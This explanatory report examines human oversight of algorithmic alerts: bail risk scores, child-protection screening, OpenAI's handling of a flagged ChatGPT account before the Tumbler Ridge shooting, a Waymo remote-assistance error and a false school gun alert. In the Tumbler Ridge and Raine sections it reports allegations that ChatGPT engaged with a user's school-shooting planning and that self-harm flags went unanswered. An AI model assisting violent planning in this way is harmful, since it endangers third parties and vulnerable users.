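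This defence is weaker for the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, not guilt or punishment. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges were pursuing a narrower or different goal. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who beat it on accuracy also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the low-skill judges do not seem to have traded accuracy for fairness.

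There is evidence, however, that judges consider their own careers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that just before their own contested elections, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their compliance returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Public pressure increased compliance without noticeably improving decisions, so higher compliance is not in itself a sign of success.

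### When screeners caught a faulty score

The best field evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, for a child's risk of being reported again or removed from home. If the removal score was 18 or above, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

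Some of the scores were wrong because a fault made database queries return zeros for information that existed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores the workers should have seen, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Most errors were small, but they created a natural test of whether workers followed faulty scores as readily as sound ones.

When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They also resisted some scores that were too high, investigating 66% of all cases marked for mandatory investigation but only 57% of those marked by mistake because of the fault.

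The investigations suggest that the workers had noticed real problems, although the recalculated score can also be wrong about a child. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases whose displayed score was too low and in 15% of the rest. The selective-labels problem arises here too, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that workers turned away.

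The workers did not know about the fault, but they could hear the caller's account and open the original records, and they had done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience probably helped, though they could not test this. The bail judges had much less information, since they usually decided from a short report before hearing from the defendant. That may be why their overrides so often added errors instead of correcting them.

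The workers also succeeded only partly. They still investigated most of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory, and they overrode about a third of all mandatory flags, which must have included many correct ones. Their behaviour shows that people can reject bad scores more often than good ones, but not that the rejections did more good than harm.

### When is a probability about one person right?

A pipeline alarm is right or wrong when it sounds, because the pipeline is either leaking or not, whereas a risk score concerns something that has not happened yet. If a defendant with an estimated 30% chance of misconduct behaves well, the score was not wrong, because a 30% chance means good behavior was more likely. The usual test, called calibration, is whether about 30 in every 100 people with that estimate go on to misbehave.

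A judge can be justified in overriding even a calibrated score. Suppose a score correctly gives a group of 100 defendants a 30% risk of misconduct if released. Half are in drug treatment, which the formula ignores. Of these, 15% would misbehave, compared with 45% of the others. A judge who releases those in treatment and detains the rest has good reason to depart from the score's ranking, even though the score is accurate for the group as a whole.

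A recommendation also depends on a judgement about which harms matter more. The figures from the mid-Atlantic city imply that about 29% of defendants released against a recommendation to detain later misbehaved, roughly twice the rate among those the algorithm recommended releasing. The flagged defendants were riskier, but most of them did nothing wrong. Under the action rule, a 29% risk justifies detention only if the harm detention prevents is about two and a half times the harm of jailing somebody needlessly. An algorithm can estimate the risk, but lawmakers and judges have to decide how to weigh a missed court date or a new crime against weeks in jail.

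For these reasons, researchers can show that a judge's overrides increased misconduct over hundreds of cases, but they usually cannot say that a particular override was a mistake.

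## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a flagged ChatGPT account and no call to police

A bail judge who believes a risk score can order the defendant's detention, but a chatbot company that believes a user is dangerous can close the account and must rely on the police to go to the user's home. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, after its software flagged conversations about gun violence. The company considered telling the police and decided against it. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. She injured about two dozen other people.

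Nobody disputes that the account was flagged and then banned, but there are conflicting claims about what happened inside OpenAI in between. Much of the detail comes from people who are suing the company.

### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two months after the attack, describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems search users' messages and behaviour for signs of harm. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which checks files against digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a rule violation or escalate the case.

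When a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate it more thoroughly and assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI can ban a user at once for breaking its rules. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Human review is necessary because violent language is common and attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them discuss an attack they are planning. Software that flags 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, would produce about 50,000 false flags. If the company forwarded every flag, the police would receive more than 500 false reports for each true one. If reviewers discarded 99% of the false flags and kept 80% of the true ones, 72 true flags and about 500 false ones would remain, so about one in eight would be true. To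 do this, reviewers must distinguish a planned attack from a novel, a history question or an outburst of anger.

A referral also makes the decision chain longer. OpenAI can ban a user on its own, and the user can appeal. After a referral, a police officer who has never seen the conversations has to accept the warning, find the person and decide what the law allows.

### The flag, the ban and the second account

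OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the company's fullest account of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). The table combines the letter with later reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flags the account, and staff review it |
| June 2025 | OpenAI decides against a police referral and bans the account |
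| After the ban | Van Rootselaar uses a second account, which OpenAI does not connect to her |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack |
| After police name the attacker | OpenAI finds the second account and gives it to the police |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI tells the Canadian government that it would now refer the first account |

OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who opened new accounts, but it failed to catch this user. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports an allegation that ChatGPT sent its last message to her on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". If so, the second account contained far more urgent evidence than the first.

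The two accounts therefore involve different failures. Staff read the first and decided not to call the police. OpenAI says it did not know about the second until after the attack, so a lower threshold for police referrals would not have helped unless the software had also sent that account to a reviewer. It is not publicly known whether the violence detectors flagged any of its messages.

The ban may also have made the danger harder to see, because it cut the link between Van Rootselaar's earlier conversations and whatever she wrote next. A reviewer who saw the second account would have had to judge it without knowing that colleagues had already banned its owner over violence. Leaving the first account open to watch it would have meant continuing to serve somebody the company considered dangerous, so the better remedy is to recognise banned users when they return. O'Leary promised to improve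 the system for doing this and to prioritise the highest-risk offenders.

### Who decided against a referral

Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its first statement, said it had found the account through its efforts to detect abuse, under the heading "furtherance of violent activities". The company said it had then considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but concluded that the activity did not meet its threshold. O'Leary gave the same reason, writing that "we did not identify credible and imminent planning". She did not say who had made the decision or whether anyone had disagreed.

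The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had debated whether to alert the police, and that some wanted to. British Columbia later sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that Altman and other leaders had overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the province bases that claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the newspaper report and the lawsuit are not independent evidence that leaders overruled anyone.

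*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed against OpenAI on 2 September 2026 by students, teachers and others who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team decided that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overrode the recommendation. In an amended complaint of 8 December, Mark Stacey, the husband of the educational assistant who died, alleges that the company rejected the recommendation twice and that concern for its reputation and valuation influenced the decision.

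OpenAI denies much of this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department reported to him, and that political and public relations factors played no part. EconoTimes reports that in a 6 December court filing the company also denied that Altman was involved, or that it had been trying to protect its valuation, its public image or a stock market flotation.

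These denials concern who made the decision and why. As reported, they don't contradict the claim that investigators recommended a referral. That claim has the most support, since it appears in both the whistleblowers' account and the complaints. The evidence about particular executives is weaker. One teacher's complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision, which means that the plaintiff believes this but does not know it first-hand. No court has tested any of these claims.

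The kind of failure depends on which side of the dispute is right. If the investigators had the authority to call the police and concluded that the evidence was too weak, they rejected the case for a referral. If they recommended a referral and somebody above them refused, their alert was stranded. Even then, the executive would have rejected a human recommendation. The software had classified the account as violating the rules on violence, and OpenAI accepted that classification when it banned the account.

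### Dangerous enough to ban

A company can reasonably ban someone from a chatbot without reporting them to the police, because a needless ban deprives someone of a service, while a needless referral may bring armed officers to an innocent person's door. The action rule therefore gives a lower threshold for a ban than for a referral, and a large gap between the two numbers is to be expected. The issue is whether OpenAI set the threshold for referrals too high.

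To count as "credible and imminent planning", a danger has to be believable and close, and there has to be a plan. The plaintiffs say the investigators found a "credible threat", while OpenAI says it did not find credible and imminent planning. Both could be true if the investigators believed that Van Rootselaar might hurt people but saw no sign that she would do so soon.

The imminence requirement is the hardest part to defend, because it excludes most early warnings, which give the police the most time to act. It makes sense for an emergency call, where the operator needs a reason to send officers right away. But a chatbot company that waits for a date and a place will be more certain when it calls, and there may be only hours left to act. The TREWS sepsis alert had the same drawback, because it was issued only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared.

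The attack came eight months after the ban, so anyone who judged in June that it was not imminent was probably right. But that was a poor reason to do nothing more, because the company could not tell when the danger became imminent. After the ban it had no further activity on the account to monitor, and it did not recognise the user's next account. A threshold that requires imminence is much safer if someone keeps checking whether the situation has changed.

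OpenAI could also have told someone other than the police. In its April description, it says that in some sensitive cases it may contact others who are better placed to help. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge hearing the lawsuits, described the user in the conversations as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". A parent or a youth mental-health service might have helped sooner and with less risk than the police. But contacting a parent can endanger a child in an abusive home, and OpenAI may not have known whom to call.

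### Was the flag right eight months early?

Whether the flag was correct depends on what it meant. The plaintiffs say the software labelled the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If the label meant that the conversations broke OpenAI's rules on violence, it was correct, and the human reviewers agreed. If it meant that the user was already planning an attack, the public evidence does not show whether it was correct, because people's intentions can change in eight months. If it meant that the user might one day attack somebody, it was a forecast, and as with a bail score, one outcome cannot show whether the forecast gave the right probability.

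To test such forecasts, researchers would need to track everyone OpenAI banned for violent conversations, most of whom have presumably hurt nobody. If one in 10,000 went on to commit a serious attack, a reviewer who predicted that a given user would not attack anyone would nearly always be right. If the figure were one in 50, OpenAI's threshold for calling the police would look reckless. The company has not published the figure and would struggle to calculate it, because it rarely learns what banned users do next.

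Documents released in December 2026 make the warning seem more obvious than it may have been to staff in June 2025. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) describes court filings according to which Van Rootselaar had played out a school shooting with ChatGPT dozens of times. The plaintiffs say that violent exchanges continued on the second account, and it would be unfair to judge the staff's decision by messages they could not yet have read.

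OpenAI makes a related argument in its December filing, as summarised by EconoTimes. It says that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or any of the plaintiffs, and that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged the user to seek professional help in more than 500 messages. The lack of any reference to the school is relevant to whether anyone could have identified the victims. It is less relevant to whether the user was dangerous, because a person can plan an attack without naming the place to a chatbot.

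The refusals are evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked. Each one also meant that the software had detected a request it should not fulfil, so a long series of them is information about the user. That information is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it.

### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

British Columbia says that the shooting could have been prevented if OpenAI had warned the police. A warning would have given them eight months to speak to Van Rootselaar and her family, check whether she could get a gun, alert the school or arrange a mental-health assessment. The police might not have done any of this, and it might not have worked. Disturbing conversations with a chatbot are not necessarily a crime, and Van Rootselaar might have told an officer who visited in June that she had been writing fiction.

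Associated Press' *Suspect in Canada school shooting was an 18-year-old* (2026) reports that the suspect had a history of mental-health contact with the police. A referral from OpenAI could have added little, since earlier police visits had not prevented the attack. But it could also have been unusually valuable, because the police had not seen her conversations and OpenAI apparently did not know about the visits, so only a referral would have brought the two kinds of evidence together.

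OpenAI has argued in court that the police's role is a reason to move the cases to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the lawsuits would overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices". Most of the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who could describe what they would have done are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot summon them.

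A referral can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to prevent an attack. Suppose that a mass shooting does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless referral, and that the police would prevent one in ten of the attacks they were warned about. A referral would then be justified if the user had more than about a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack. However, this calculation treats each referral separately. If a company referred everyone above that threshold, the police might receive hundreds of reports for each real attacker and have too little time to investigate any of them properly. Their chance of preventing an attack would then fall, and the threshold would rise.

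### Looser criteria and more referrals

OpenAI responded mainly by changing its criteria for referring accounts to police. Reviewers no longer need a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack before they can find a risk of imminent violence. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

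That statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because everyone at OpenAI now knows what the user did. A better test would be to give reviewers a set of old cases, including this one with the identifying details removed, and see which ones they would refer to the police. The company could then count how many harmless users they would refer under the same criteria.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had been changing its referral rules "over the past several months", so some of the changes probably came before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force, staff could have used them to review accounts banned under the old ones. O'Leary did not mention such a review. It would have been a small task compared with monitoring hundreds of millions of users, and it might have led staff back to the June account before the attack.

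OpenAI reportedly used to make about 15 to 30 referrals a year, but it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, over 26 times the higher of the earlier figures. The looser criteria are an obvious explanation, although better detection, more users or more violent conversations could also have contributed.

The company gave no data on outcomes, so the increase does not show whether the new policy is better. If the police found a serious danger in 50 of the 200 cases, the old threshold was missing many people who needed attention. If they found only one, the other 199 people may have faced a needless police inquiry. That one case might still justify the policy, but with outcome data the public could weigh it against the needless inquiries. OpenAI's reviewers could also learn which of their judgements were right, which they seldom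 find out otherwise.

O'Leary promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, which should reduce delays once OpenAI decides to refer a case. She also promised that the company would periodically check the thresholds at which its software flags violence. But neither her letter nor the April description identifies who makes the final decision on a referral, or what investigators can do if that person refuses. If the plaintiffs are right about June 2025, looser criteria would not fix the central problem. OpenAI could address it by letting the investigators call the police themselves, or by requiring anyone who overrules them to record the reasons.

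### The case against reporting more users

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. In its April description, OpenAI says that users may discuss violence in fictional, historical, political or personal ways. Someone who wants help resisting violent thoughts may stop asking for it if the conversation could lead to a police visit. A wider reporting policy could therefore drive away some of the people it was meant to reach, and the company would lose the chance to direct them to a doctor or a helpline.

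Mistaken reports can do serious harm. After one referral, a Brazilian man spent 54 days in detention, though a single case cannot show how often referrals go wrong. OpenAI has little control over what happens once it has passed on a name. The same report might lead to a welfare check in one country and months in jail in another, so no single worldwide threshold for reporting could match the potential harm everywhere.

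Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has argued for requiring transparency from AI companies instead of wider reporting to the police. Companies could publish their thresholds, the number of accounts they review and refer, and the outcomes of those referrals. Outsiders could then judge whether a threshold was too high, and companies would not have to report every disturbing conversation. Transparency might have exposed a policy that produced only a few dozen referrals a year from a service with hundreds of millions of users, and let the public debate it before anybody died. It would not, by itself, have alerted the police to the June 2025 account.

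OpenAI told the Canadian government about the ban and the second account. But *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the conversations. OpenAI also asked the Californian court to keep them sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law on stored communications. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Corley rejected these arguments on 3 December. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She allowed the parties to withhold passages about making weapons and explosives.

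Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the people who examine the company's safety systems are the same people who profit from the company. Marple wants an independent authority over such decisions. A regulator could audit a sample of the cases a company decided not to refer and find errors that don't show up in a count of referrals, but more strangers would then read private conversations.

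### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to alert the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September, and British Columbia sued on 21 September. The province wants damages to help cover a replacement school, mental-health care and other costs. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

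Altman had apologised to the town in the spring, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, and David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW, 2026). The apology was not an admission that the law required OpenAI to call the police, and the company is contesting the lawsuits. By mid-September it had filed dozens of motions asking a U.S. court to dismiss them (Weichel, 2026). The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 February 2027 and has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

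A central legal question is whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn. People in the United States generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI is not a therapist, although some users confide in ChatGPT as if it were one. Under such a rule, the missing references to the school and the plaintiffs would let OpenAI argue that no particular victim was identifiable.

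In a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument about knowledge is harder to make for Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the conversations and discussed calling the police.

A legal duty would also change how companies behave, because making them liable only for threats that their staff had read would give them a reason to read fewer conversations. If they were instead liable for every attack by a user they had flagged, they would have a reason to refer almost everyone to the police and leave them to sort the reports. Limiting the duty to cases that meet a published standard, and protecting companies that apply it honestly, would reduce both incentives, but lawmakers would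 still have to choose the standard.

In June 2025, Canada had no online harms law in force that could have settled whether OpenAI had to call the police. The government's previous attempt at one, Bill C-63, was aimed mainly at social media and lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. O'Leary's letter contains promises to ministers, but the letter itself creates no penalty for breaking them.

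### Self-harm flags in the Raine case

At Tumbler Ridge, a person read the flagged conversations. By contrast, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm, but that the flags led to no human review or intervention. If that is true, nobody rejected the flags or held a stranded alert, because the chain had no human operator. Even perfectly accurate flags would have had no effect outside the conversation.

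OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statements that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI similarly cites 500 messages about professional help in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, and in both cases it presents the messages as evidence that the system responded properly. But advice to seek help leaves the next step to the person in danger, who may be least able to take it. After dozens of such messages have changed nothing, another is unlikely to be an adequate response.

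OpenAI has since allowed parents to link their accounts to a teenager's. If the software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification. The alert includes only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, not the conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI also announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact. A parent in the next room can respond much faster than a police force in another country, but the company can alert parents only if the family has already linked the accounts.

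## Remote reviewers of a robotaxi and a school gun detector

Like the OpenAI staff who had to judge a user from written messages, people who review camera images for a machine work at a distance, but they usually have to answer much faster. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a query about it to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered wrongly, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Three months earlier, software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, had flagged a student's snack bag as a gun. Reviewers cancelled that alert within two minutes, but police officers still confronted the student at gunpoint.

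### The question in Austin

Waymo's cars drive themselves within set areas but can send requests for help to a person elsewhere. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB defines this remote assistance as information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle. Assistants do more than answer these requests. After a Waymo collided with a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, an assistant phoned 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

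At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, the Austin bus was picking up children on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The Waymo, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside the Waymo. The assistant replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

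The car was right to stop, and its question suggests that the software had recognised a possible school bus with its signals on. The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why the assistant disagreed. The question covered two things at once, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have shown which the assistant believed. An "I can't tell" option would also help, for the same reason that Enbridge's analysts needed a way to report that their model had stopped working.

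The other traffic may have been misleading, since five other vehicles passed this bus illegally while its signals were on. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, although the NTSB gives only the order of events.

### Advice that worked as permission

If remote assistance is only advice, the car should be able to weigh an answer against what its own cameras show. In Austin, the assistant's answer most likely worked as permission to go. The order of events does not prove this, because a software fault had contributed to earlier cases in which Waymos stopped for buses and then drove on. Either the software had not recognised the extended stop arms, or it gave the answer more weight. The NTSB has not said whether the car could have rejected the answer.

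An invented example shows why one person's answer should not always settle the matter. Suppose a car calculates a 95% chance that a bus's signals are on, and assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time. In 10,000 such stops, the signals would be on in 9,500 and off in 500. Assistants would wrongly answer "No" in 190 of the 9,500 and correctly answer "No" in 490 of the 500. The signals would therefore be on in 190 of the 680 cases with a "No", or 28%, and in those cases the car should stay where it is.

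A second assistant's "No" would reduce that chance to below 1%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, so the second would need a different view or a longer video.

Waiting delays a passenger by perhaps a minute, while passing the bus could kill a child. Waymo could therefore let a "Yes" take effect at once, since it only keeps the car stopped, but require more evidence before a "No" lets the car move. The car could also keep checking for stop arms after receiving the answer, and remain stopped if it detected one.

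### What Waymo changed

Waymo had tried to fix its school bus problem before the January incident. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated its software on 17 November 2025 because its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then kept going. Waymo said the new version performed better than human drivers. In December it notified the federal road safety regulator of a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

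The incidents continued. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen by January 2026, none involving a collision. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one more on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

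Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said that the company is evaluating each incident and has already added some fixes to its software. He also said that Waymo was working with the school district to collect data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to a report carried by The Verge Today. Better detection would mean fewer questions for remote assistants, but a wrong answer could still release a car that had correctly stopped. Peña's statements do not make clear whether Waymo has changed how its cars treat those answers. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about robotaxi companies' use of remote assistants.

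Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, which shows how badly human drivers can do. But the comparison is less relevant here, because the car did better than those drivers until it received the assistant's answer.

### How an alert reaches the police in Baltimore County

The system at Kenwood had more layers of review. Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, makes software that searches video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County's school system introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by the following spring. Omnilert's monitoring staff review what the software flags and forward some of it to the schools.

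According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), safety specialists in the school system's central office then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Nobody is supposed to take further action on a cancelled alert. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

True alerts are very rare. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. This implies that fewer than four in 10,000 flagged objects required a call. Some of the other alerts were reasonable because they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

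The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alerts a day across the county, according to Focal News' *Students Sue Baltimore County Schools, Police, and AI Vendor* (2026). At that rate, a typical principal would see one about every two weeks, while the central office would see all 12 every day. The school system therefore had good reason to leave the decision to the central office, which had far more practice.

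### What happened to the cancellation

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old student Taki Allen was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice. The inspector general found that the gun-detection software had reacted mainly to the position and angle of his hand, which held an object that stuck out slightly past his fingers. According to the students' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert.

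| Time | Message | Who received it | What it conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert | Five people in the school system and ten in the police | A possible gun, with a link to the video |
| By 7:06 p.m. | Cancellation | The principal, among others | The reviewers had found no threat |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal's report | The school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school | The original alert |
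| After 7:17 p.m. | The officer's call | The local police precinct | A possible weapon at the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | None | Police reach the school | They are responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Two school safety managers and a police representative had decided to cancel the alert. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that the principal told the inspector general's investigators she had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She said she noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who told her that officers had already cleared the school grounds. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation text.

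The lawsuit presents her actions less favourably. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) summarises the allegation that she took a screenshot of the footage more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The students' lawyer says that she "overrides the cancellation", which implies that she knew about it. According to the inspector general, she had not noticed it. The remedy depends on which account is right. A clearer rule about who may overrule the reviewers would stop a deliberate override, but it would not help a principal who did not know that the alert had been cancelled.

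The resource officer called the precinct because it was after school hours. By the time officers arrived, they were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. That description did not convey that the report came from software whose alerts were nearly always false, or that reviewers had examined the image and found no gun. At least one member of the police department knew about the cancellation from taking part in the review. The public accounts do not establish how many of the ten police recipients had read the cancellation, or why none of them stopped the response.

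Allen said officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the Doritos bag, The Banner reported. Three other students say police handcuffed and searched them too. The four sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026, and no court has yet tested their claims.

Kenwood is partly a case of over-reliance, since the software and Omnilert's staff were wrong, though the central office corrected the mistake 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Its reviewers had formal authority to end the matter but no practical way to do so, because anyone with a copy of the alert could still pass it on. Waymo's assistant was in the opposite position. The NTSB defines the role as advisory, but the assistant's answer apparently allowed the car to proceed.

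### Making a cancellation stick

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and a simple calculation supports this. If each recipient independently had a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that at least one would miss it would be 54% with 15 recipients and 23% with five. Most people who miss a cancellation will not call the police, but a single call can bring officers to the school.

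The inspector general also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everybody sees the alert in the same format. An app could show "cancelled" across the image, which would be hard to overlook while zooming in. A text message doesn't change after it arrives, so a later message has to correct it. Even with an app, a screenshot taken before the cancellation would not update.

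A cancellation therefore has to reach the people who send officers, as well as those who received the alert. In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system. Dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and tell officers when a call had started with an AI alert. If every alert had a number that stayed on its images, a dispatcher could look up the alert in seconds. This check would have worked at Kenwood even if the principal and the resource officer had both missed the cancellation.

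Each person who can start a response should have to confirm the cancellation, because proof that a phone received the message is not enough. The central office should phone anyone who has not confirmed within a minute or two. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The police themselves therefore need to be able to confirm that they have called off their officers.

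Even when a cancellation is binding, the procedure should allow for reviewers being wrong. Suppose that one in 100 forwarded alerts shows a real gun and that reviewers mistakenly cancel one in 20 of those. About one in 2,000 cancelled alerts would then involve a gun. A school shooting is so harmful that some people might want a police response even at those odds. But phoning the reviewers or checking the live cameras takes very little time and would usually settle the question without armed officers.

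A teacher who sees a gun should call the police immediately, whatever the software or its reviewers have concluded. Making every report wait for central approval would be dangerous when the software misses a gun. Matthews reports that a student injured in a 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert because its software allegedly failed to detect the gunman's weapon. The teacher would be reporting new evidence, whereas the Kenwood principal was passing on an image that the reviewers had already examined. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that designated reviewers should have to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation in a case like the principal's.

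The school system said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations. In November 2025 it retrained administrators, who are now supposed to contact senior safety staff directly if they have concerns. The inspector general could not verify who had attended the original training, because the school system had no attendance logs. Training is useful, but principals have to remember the procedure while they believe a student has a gun, and a status check by the dispatcher would depend less on anyone's memory.

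### What a reviewer needs in order to answer well

A still image may catch a flashing light while it is off, so an assistant looking at a school bus needs a few seconds of video with a clear view of the stop arms. The NTSB's preliminary report does not specify what the assistant in Austin saw. At Kenwood, an enlarged picture of a hand left out most of the clues to what it held. Video from a few minutes earlier might have shown the students eating their snacks.

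Reviewers also need to know what the machine has detected and how reliable its confidence score is. If the software really displayed a 90% probability at Kenwood, that number was probably badly calibrated, given how few of the forwarded alerts required the police. But that low rate covers alerts with every score, so it cannot prove that the 90% was wrong. Omnilert could settle the question by publishing how often alerts at each score turn out to show real guns. It could then display that rate in place of the software's own number.

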